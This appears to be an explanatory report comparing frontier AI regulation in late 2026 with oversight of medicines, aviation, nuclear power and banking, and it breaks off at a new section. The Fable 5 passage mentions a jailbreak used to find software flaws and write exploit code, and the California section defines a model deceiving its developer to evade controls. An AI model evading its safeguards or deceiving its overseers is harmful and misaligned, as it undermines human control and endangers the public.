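# Why frontier AI is regulated more lightly than aviation, medicines, nuclear power or banking, and whether that will last

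## How aviation, medicines, nuclear power and banks are overseen

In most countries a company may build and release the most capable AI systems without asking a regulator for permission. Before it could sell a new drug, put a new airliner into service, start up a reactor or take deposits from the public, it would have to satisfy a government agency, sometimes over many years, and officials would keep checking afterwards. The difference is puzzling because few people claim that advanced AI is harmless. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds above which the risk from a model would be intolerable. Some observers expect the law to catch up, as it did with older technologies. Others expect the difference to last, and a third group thinks that lighter rules suit AI.

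Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, adopt a British government definition that covers models able to perform a wide variety of tasks as well as or better than the most advanced models. A model that qualifies one year may therefore not qualify the next. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Legislators need measurable criteria, so they usually identify these companies by revenue and by training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model, often with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Koessler and colleagues call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that a developer can forecast before training starts.

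The regulatory gap is the difference between what the law requires of frontier developers and what it requires of firms in older high-hazard industries. The gap has more than one dimension because a legislature can control a hazard in several ways. Under prior approval, nobody may sell or use a product until a regulator has judged the results of required tests. Under continuous supervision, officials stay in ongoing contact with a firm and may see its records and question its staff at any time. A disclosure rule is much lighter. The firm must publish its safety plans or report incidents, but it doesn't need permission to proceed.

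Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened, works through the courts. American judges generally ask whether a firm took reasonable care, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that following industry custom is not a sure defence. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court weighed the price of a receiver against the value of the cargo lost without it, and found a breach of duty. The older industries face liability as well as regulation. Liability has the least effect in nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the industry owes after an accident at the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap does not limit the harm itself. Preventing the worst accidents therefore depends mostly on licensing.

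In the United States, regulators hold some version of five powers over aviation, medicines, nuclear power and banking: to refuse entry to the market, prescribe tests, inspect at any time, investigate accidents, and order a business to stop. A disclosure rule alone gives a regulator none of these powers. The agencies that hold them differ between industries.

| Power | Medicines | Aviation | Nuclear power | Banks |
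|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse entry | Approval of each drug | Certificates for the design and for each aircraft | Licences to build and to operate | Charter and deposit insurance |
| Prescribe tests | Controlled trials in patients | Engineering analysis, ground and flight tests | Safety analysis of the plant | Capital ratios and stress tests |
| Inspect | Trial sites and factories | Factories, airlines and repair shops | Inspectors based at the plant | Examiners with standing access |
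| Investigate | The drug regulator itself | A separate accident board | The nuclear regulator itself | Bank regulators and their inspectors general |
| Order a stop | Hold on a trial, withdrawal of approval | Grounding | Shutdown | Restrictions on business, closure |

### Medicines

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls a drug company's experiments as well as its products, so a company can break the law years before it has anything to sell. Before trying a new compound on people, it must file an application with animal and toxicity data, manufacturing details and a plan of the study. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the agency's reviewers then have 30 days to let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold. Holds are rare, but reviewers may impose one if, for instance, volunteers would face unreasonable risk or the investigators lack qualifications.

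Trials normally run in three phases:

- Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people for several months, to find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects. About 70 percent of drugs go on.
- Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients for anything up to two years. It adds safety data and helps researchers design the larger studies. About 33 percent go on.
- Phase 3 tests whether the drug works, in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and picks up rarer side effects that smaller studies miss. Between 25 and 30 percent go on.

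Multiplying these rates together leaves 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1. Most of the filtering happens during testing, when companies drop disappointing drugs, and the agency's final decision is a further filter.

Companies design their own drug trials and may ignore suggestions from FDA staff. The FDA allows them "wide latitude" so long as a study protects its participants and meets federal standards. The law is stricter about the evidence needed for approval. Since the early 1960s it has required "adequate and well-controlled investigations", which the FDA long interpreted as at least two, to guard against a chance result. By the usual statistical convention, a drug with no effect has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance (1/40 × 1/40) of looking effective in both of two independent trials.

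In February 2026 the FDA's leaders made one trial, instead of two, the default requirement for approving a new drug. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, note that since 1997 the law has allowed approval on a single trial with confirmative evidence, such as animal models or data on related drugs. The change was smaller than it sounds, because roughly 60 percent of first-of-a-kind drugs in the previous five years had already won approval on one study, according to the Associated Press in *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (2026). Janet Woodcock, a former head of the agency's drug centre, expected the new policy to matter mainly for common diseases, since the agency had long accepted single trials for cancer and rare-disease drugs.

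Once its trials are complete, the company applies for approval. The agency spends up to 60 days checking that the application is fit for review. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the agency then aims to decide within six months for priority applications and ten for standard ones. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 puts the median time from receipt to first approval at an estimated 8.0 months for priority applications and 12.0 for standard ones. According to preliminary figures, 76 percent of the priority applications and 68 percent of the standard ones filed a year earlier won approval in the first round of review. A company whose application is turned down receives a list of deficiencies and may try again. The fee for reviewing an application with clinical data is $4,600,753 in fiscal year 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.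 The company also pays for the trials, which cost far more.

The FDA continues to oversee a drug after approving it. It can require further studies as a condition of approval, and Phase 4 trials follow several thousand patients once the drug is on the market. Even a Phase 3 trial with 3,000 participants will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, so regulators expect to discover some risks only once the drug is in use. If those risks prove serious enough, the FDA can withdraw its approval.

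### Aviation

Aviation regulators check both that a design is safe and that each aircraft matches it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate. The FAA's *How it Works* divides the process into seven phases, beginning with a briefing on the proposed aircraft and ending with the type certificate and a production certificate for the factory. Each new aircraft then needs an airworthiness approval, which, under the federal regulations in the eCFR, certifies that it conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. No one may lawfully fly a civil aircraft in the United States without an airworthiness certificate, a rule that the National Academies trace to the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Airlines also need their own certificate.

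The FAA says certification takes five to nine years for a new type of aircraft and three to five for an amended version of an existing one. Developing a new airliner costs many billions of dollars, but manufacturers seldom publish how much of that goes on certification.

Aviation also has the best-known safety number of the four industries, and people often misread it. In American practice, as Koessler and colleagues report, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 10^-9, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The limit applies to each such failure condition and not to the aircraft as a whole. The International Federation of Airworthiness sets out the reasoning. The starting point is an overall objective for all of an aircraft's systems of less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10^-7 per hour. If a large aircraft has about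 100 conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each may use up a hundredth of that allowance:

10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

European guidance, as the training firm Sassofia (2024) restates it, defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to see in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The figure is roughly consistent with that definition. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years will log 90 million hours, and a failure at the limit would have about a 9 percent chance of occurring at least once in that time. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, they would together produce about nine accidents, so the standard is demanding but does not guarantee perfect safety.

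Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, so engineers reach the figure by analysis. They list what could fail, estimate how often each part will fail, and work out which combinations of failures would be fatal. The result can be wrong if the list is incomplete or the assumptions are mistaken. The Boeing 737 MAX went through about five years of certification, from January 2012 to March 2017, and FAA pilots and engineers flight-tested its controls, including MCAS, an automatic system that could push the nose down. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and 346 people died.

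The two remaining powers, grounding aircraft and investigating accidents, were both used afterwards. The FAA grounded the aircraft for about twenty months. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not write rules or certify aircraft, criticised Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. The board's independence matters because an investigation may find fault with the agency that approved the design. The United States has no equivalent body for medicines or nuclear power.

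### Nuclear power

Nuclear regulators license each plant at a specific site, along with the company that runs it. Operators need licences to build, operate and decommission a facility, and the regulator can withdraw them, according to *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of safety regimes for the International Center for Future Generations. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers two routes. The older one requires a construction permit first and an operating licence later, when the plant is nearly ready. The newer one combines both in a single licence, so the company settles most safety questions before construction begins.

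The owners of the country's two newest large reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took the combined route. They applied in March 2008 and received the licence in February 2012, nearly four years later. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, but this is a target, and it is too early to tell how long reviews will actually take. The NRC charges applicants by the hour for its staff's work, but applicants spend more on preparing the evidence. NuScale, a developer of small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million on the material for its first design application.

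Once a plant is running, the NRC keeps resident inspectors there. They have offices on the site, walk the plant and watch the staff work. They are there because a reactor that is safe when it opens can become unsafe through poor maintenance or careless operation, and an annual visit might miss the change. Operators must also update their safety analysis when new information comes in.

The numerical goals limit how often two events should happen. Behrens and Özcan put the limit for damage to the reactor core at 10^-4 (one in 10,000) per reactor-year, and the limit for a large release of radioactivity at 10^-6 (one in a million). A hundred reactors exactly at the first limit would have one damaged core a century on average. The second limit is a hundred times lower, so the regime relies on the reactor building and emergency systems to prevent a large release in all but about one in a hundred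 accidents that damage the core.

Sources disagree about how these numbers are used in practice. Behrens and Özcan describe them as levels that American operators must show they meet. Koessler and colleagues say US nuclear regulators use risk thresholds indirectly, to decide which safety measures to require. The second account is closer to the NRC's position, since the commission adopted its safety goals in 1986 as a policy statement. Operators mostly have to comply with detailed engineering rules, and the goals help the regulator judge whether those rules are strict enough.

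European practice varies. Behrens and Özcan report a stricter French limit for core damage, apparently one in 100,000 per reactor-year (their text misprints the exponent). Britain relies more on the operator's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant is safe enough for its stated use. The operator must also show that reducing the risk further would cost disproportionately more than it was worth. Koessler and colleagues report that British regulators regard a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 10^-4 and broadly acceptable below 10^-6. Between those levels, officials have to judge each case on its merits, which is more demanding than checking a result against a limit.

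### Banks

Banks differ from the other three because the hazard is the failure of the firm itself. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at once and lends the money for years, so a loss of confidence can destroy even a bank whose loans are mostly good, and the panic may spread to others. To open a bank in the United States, the founders need a charter from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks. In practice they also need deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Officials examine the business plan, the managers and the funding. The OCC aims to decide on a complete application in about 120 days. The main cost of entry is the starting capital, which the owners must keep in the business and which is commonly tens of millions of dollars even for a small bank.

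Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The rules set a minimum in proportion to the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe holdings count for less than risky ones. An American government bond adds nothing to the total, while an ordinary business loan has traditionally counted in full. Under the international standards known as Basel III, the most strictly defined kind of capital must equal at least 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, so a bank with $100 billion of them needs at least $4.5 billion of this capital.

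Large banks need more capital, and stress tests determine how much. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, invents a recession with, say, unemployment at 10 percent and a steep fall in house prices, and estimates how much each bank would lose. The bank must then hold a buffer equal to the projected fall in its capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent. Suppose the test would reduce a bank's ratio from 12 percent to 8.5 percent, and its planned dividends come to 0.5 percent. Its buffer is 3.5 + 0.5 = 4 percent, which is added to the 4.5 percent minimum for a total requirement of 8.5 percent. The largest banks also face a capital surcharge. A bank that falls into its buffer may stay open but must restrict dividends and bonuses, so it is penalized well before it would fail.

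The Basel rules also contain a safety target. The formula for banks that measure credit risk with their own models is set so that losses have about a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding capital each year. Like aviation's billion-hour figure, this probability comes from a model. It is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how many borrowers default at the same time.

Regulators use examiners as well as ratios because a bank can change its risks in an afternoon. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such banks submit daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and examiners spend most of their time reading them. They also meet the board and managers below it, and can demand documents that the standard forms don't cover. They look first at whether the bank manages its own risks competently, and examine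 the underlying data when something seems wrong. Much of what they find stays confidential, so supervision, unlike a disclosure rule, tells the regulator far more than it tells the public.

Supervisors can do this without being based at the bank. The OCC bases staff permanently at the largest banks, but British regulators generally do not, because they can get almost everything they need to see electronically. In the euro area, the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks directly and leaves most smaller ones to national authorities.

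### Approving products and supervising firms

In all four industries, a firm must show that it is safe before it exposes the public to the hazard. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and food, public agencies decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must prove that they stay within it. If nobody knows whether a drug is toxic or a wing will hold, the product stays off the market, whereas under liability or a disclosure rule the company may sell it until somebody demonstrates harm. Banking fits the pattern only loosely, because no founder can prove that a bank will never fail. The law instead requires the owners to put up money against that possibility, and regulators keep supervising the bank after it opens.

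The safety targets for aviation, nuclear power and banking are also closer than they look. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, aviation's overall objective of one accident in 10 million hours equals 3 in 10,000 a year. The American goal for core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year per reactor, and the Basel formula implies about 10 in 10,000 a year per bank. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of disaster, and a damaged core that stays inside its containment may kill no one. Medicines have no such target. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms, and will accept side effects in a cancer treatment that would rule out a headache pill.

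A more basic difference is what the regulator approves. Medicines regulators approve a product. A pill made in ten years' time should be chemically identical to the one in the trial, so the evidence gathered before approval remains good, and the agency can put most of its effort into a single decision. Bank regulators oversee a firm whose activities keep changing. A charter granted last year is little evidence about the loans the bank made last week, so most of the work has to come after approval. Aviation is closer to medicines because regulators approve a fixed design, although maintenance and pilots need continuing oversight. Nuclear power has both a long approval process and permanent inspection, and bears the cost of both.

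## What the law requires of frontier AI developers at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, a company can release a frontier model in the European Union, the United States or Britain without official approval. In China, it must pass a government review before offering the model to the public. The European Commission can order a model off the market, American states mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, and Britain has no statute on frontier AI.

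### The European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive body, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it may argue that the model poses no such risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets well ahead, so officials should often learn of a model before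 its training ends, though the notice gives them no right to stop it.

Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets out the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies. Signatories promise to submit a first report within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

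A signatory must also send a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees models. The report is due by the day of release, though in some circumstances the company may send the full version up to 15 working days later. Officials may therefore still be reading it when customers are already using the model, because the company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. The FDA spends months reviewing the equivalent documents before a new drug can be sold.

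The Commission's strongest powers start once a model is on the market. It can demand documents and information from the developer. If it still can't tell whether the developer is complying, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can obtain access to the model through a software interface or to the source code, and may appoint outside experts to run the tests. Under Article 93 it can then request that the developer correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

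The Commission can therefore investigate a developer and order it to stop. Its power to inspect is weaker than a bank examiner's, because it needs specific grounds before it can test a model. It can require testing but lets the developer choose most of the tests, and it cannot refuse a model entry to the market. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has approached OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, about safety incidents.

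Older laws can also stop an AI product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of Italian users, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. The authority was enforcing privacy law, so it didn't need to decide whether the model was dangerous.

### American states

California, New York and Illinois have the most extensive American laws on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three by the think tank AEI, groups their requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection, according to *United States*, a survey by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

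California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases a new one. A "large" developer, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, review the framework each year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company.

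The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute also defines these incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if the model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

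California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, including a failure to follow its own published framework. This gives the developer's promises legal force. But the developer writes the framework, and no official has to agree that its limits are strict enough. A developer that promised little and did what it promised could comply with the law while taking risks that a nuclear or aviation regulator would not allow.

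New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's thresholds for compute and revenue. National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, explains that the law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. The duties resemble California's, but developers have 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident, and 24 hours in the most urgent cases. Large developers must also register with the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

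New York has put the office that will run the scheme inside its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. But developers only have to register, publish and report, which is much less than giving examiners standing access, as banks must. The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the companies' frameworks. The final act is weaker than the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been a legal standard of safety, though the developer would have been the first to judge whether its model met it. The governor and legislature later replaced this standard with rules close to California's.

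Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. It adds annual independent audits of developers' compliance, which neither California nor New York requires. Tam says the audits begin in 2028. An auditor can confirm that a company carried out the tests in its framework without concluding that the model is safe.

The state fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, New York's maximum fine of $3 million is 0.03 percent of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3 percent would be $300 million. A state could seek penalties for several violations at once, so the actual difference may be smaller. The state laws also contain no equivalent of the Commission's power to withdraw a model. In November 2026 California published recommendations for further legislation, including ongoing oversight of developers and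 ways for the state to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### The June 2026 executive order

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, although several bills would require audits or tests before release. Federal policy has instead come from President Donald Trump, who signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order sets up a voluntary review of new models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that some of his officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI". Trump had been about to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, but cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology figures lobbied against it.

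The review covers only cyber risks. Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies develop a classified set of benchmarks for a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would presumably fall outside the definition.

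Developers may ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they may give officials access for up to 30 days before offering it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners, who might include operators of critical infrastructure. Trusted partners get the model before the general public, so officials could see it well over a month before its public release. But the order gives officials no power to delay that release. Section 3(c) also bars reading that part of the order as authority for compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits.

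Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of being assessed, since the NSA director decides which models to designate. But the order doesn't compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so if a company declines to take part, the NSA may have to wait until the model is on sale.

Officials had 60 days to design the scheme and reviewed it with companies in early August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the public doesn't know the thresholds, the models covered or the trusted partners. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework.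 It makes sense to keep some tests of hacking ability secret, because a detailed list of what worries the NSA would help attackers. But while the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether the government treats companies alike. Bank supervision is also confidential, but the capital rules that examiners enforce are public.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration showed that it could take a model off the market anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says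 in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had about 90 minutes to comply and no means of checking users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone.

The trigger was a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. Spencer Fane traces it to researchers at Amazon, who had used Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, the flaws were minor and other companies' models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an interest in the threat being seen that way, but on the day of the suspension the government had given it only verbal evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions speculation that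 officials had singled the company out, since the Department of War had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February.

Commerce relied on export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department tell a single company, in a private "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers, as Just Security notes, but never before to cut off all foreign nationals everywhere.

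The legal basis was weak. After Bloomberg published the letter, the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions Commerce had cited. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet Commerce had applied it to foreigners of every nationality. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits better, but it authorises controls only on exports, and it isn't clear that anything was exported.

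Export rules are hard to apply to Fable 5 because customers never receive the model. They send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers, without seeing the weights or the source code. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release.

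Commerce could answer that access to a model is enough to copy it through distillation, in which a rival asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the argument unpersuasive because, for ordinary software, the rules on transfers to foreigners inside the country exempt the finished program, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with great effort. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

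In late June Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June it withdrew the restrictions altogether, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised to address security risks, inform the government of malicious activity and work with it on standards for future releases. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the withdrawal letter contained no criteria for reimposing it and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

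In practice, the federal government could order a stop, but not in the way that regulators of older industries can. When the FDA puts a trial on hold, it must rely on published grounds and explain its decision in writing. Commerce, by contrast, acted under a law written for a different purpose, and export control decisions are exempt from most of the usual rules on administrative procedure and judicial review. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but objected that this power should rest on a statute with a transparent and fair process.

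The episode may also have made the voluntary review harder to refuse, because other companies saw a competitor lose two products in an evening. Spencer Fane calls the framework coercive in practice and reports that, after a government request, OpenAI initially released its GPT-5.6 model only to approved customers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, and Trump called it morally binding. It has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

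- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

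Large banks also have all four layers, in the form of risk controls, internal audit, outside auditors and board committees. Government examiners can also review the auditors' reports and dispute their findings. The accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, and the companies will work out standards among themselves. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report of 4 December, the companies promised to have the internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. The oversight committee is to meet by 31 January 2027.

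The accord could still matter if the companies keep to it, since outside auditors may find faults that a developer has missed or chosen to ignore. It would also cover all six companies more than a year before Illinois's audits begin. But a signatory that dropped its auditor would face no legal penalty under the accord itself, though it would be embarrassed and might anger the president.

### Britain

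British law does not require AI developers to have their models tested by the government, although Britain has some of the most experienced government testers of AI. The government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests models by agreement with developers, often before release. Anthropic lists it among the organisations that tried to defeat Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If the institute found a dangerous flaw, it could warn the company and ministers, but it could not block the release.

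British laws on particular uses of AI still apply. For example, the information commissioner can order a company to stop misusing personal data, and the medicines regulator can act against unsafe diagnostic software. None of these laws makes an official responsible for deciding whether a frontier model itself is safe enough.

### China

In China, companies need permission to release some AI services. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. The company submits its own safety assessment, information about its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China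 (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials test the service before the file goes to the CAC's national office.

A filing is formally lighter than a licence in Chinese administrative law, but in practice the company waits for the CAC's decision, so the filing works as a form of prior approval. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, offered its Ernie chatbot by invitation from March 2023 but opened it to the public only on 31 August, after regulators had cleared it. By the end of March 2025 the CAC had accepted 346 services. An application built on a model that has already passed usually needs only a simpler local registration.

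The government also prescribes the tests. A technical document of February 2024, the forerunner of the current national standard, lists 31 risks. They cover content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringements of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialist uses. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

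The Chinese tests measure how a chatbot usually answers, chiefly on sensitive subjects, and would be a poor way to discover a rare but catastrophic ability. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass one part of the assessment, whereas an aircraft designer has to show that a fatal failure will occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee published a governance framework that discusses weapons and loss of control over AI, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

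The CAC can also inspect companies and, under Article 21 of the measures, suspend a service. Article 19 requires companies to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model, use it internally or offer it only abroad without this review.

### Where the gap is widest

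The table compares these regimes with American oversight of the four older industries. "By agreement" means that a developer may refuse.

| Regime | Refuse entry | Prescribe tests | Inspect | Investigate | Order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aviation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a separate board | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes, with inspectors on site | Yes | Yes |
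| Banks | Yes | Yes | Yes, with standing access | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier AI, EU | No | Partly: developers must test but largely choose the methods | On specific grounds | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier AI, United States | No | No | By agreement | Partly, through state reporting laws | Once, through export controls of doubtful legality |
| Frontier AI, China | Yes, for public services | Yes, mainly for content | Yes | Yes | Yes |

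In the United States and Britain, the gap between frontier AI and the other industries is widest before release, because no official can prescribe a test or block a model that fails one. The gap is also wide during development, there and in the EU and China. American regulators control a drug company's experiments on people and license a reactor before anyone builds it, but a developer in any of these places may train a frontier model and use it internally without anyone's permission. The EU's early notification and California's summaries of internal risk give officials some information about this stage but no power to intervene.

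The gap between frontier AI and the other four industries has narrowed most in the rules that apply after release. At the end of 2024, none of the American incident-reporting laws was in force and the EU's duties on general-purpose models had not begun. By January 2027, developers will have to report serious incidents in both the United States and the EU, in some cases within days. The European Commission can already have a dangerous model withdrawn. American officials also test some models before release, but no federal law requires developers to give them early access.

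## The case that the gap will close

People who expect the gap to close think frontier AI will outgrow light rules, as food and medicines did. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, an AI advocacy group, says AI is less regulated than sandwiches. In a summer 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he imagined opening a sandwich shop in New York. A health inspector who found 18 rats in the kitchen would forbid him to sell food. But if he said he would instead release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, or a system that could make bioweapons for terrorists, the inspector would have to let him.

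The comparison is exaggerated, since California requires large developers to report incidents and victims can sue them anywhere in the country. But Tegmark is right about the inspector, who can close a kitchen before anyone falls ill, whereas no American statute lets an official block a model before its release. Tegmark thinks the situation is so absurd that it is provoking opposition from people as far apart as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist.

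Even if the light regulation of frontier AI is an anomaly, it could last a long time, so people who expect the gap to close need to explain what will close it. They point to four possible causes: harm that the public can see, a change in how people think about software, companies' dislike of conflicting state laws, and companies' wish for rules that also bind their rivals. Any of these could lead to regulation without the others, and they would produce different laws.

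### Visible harm

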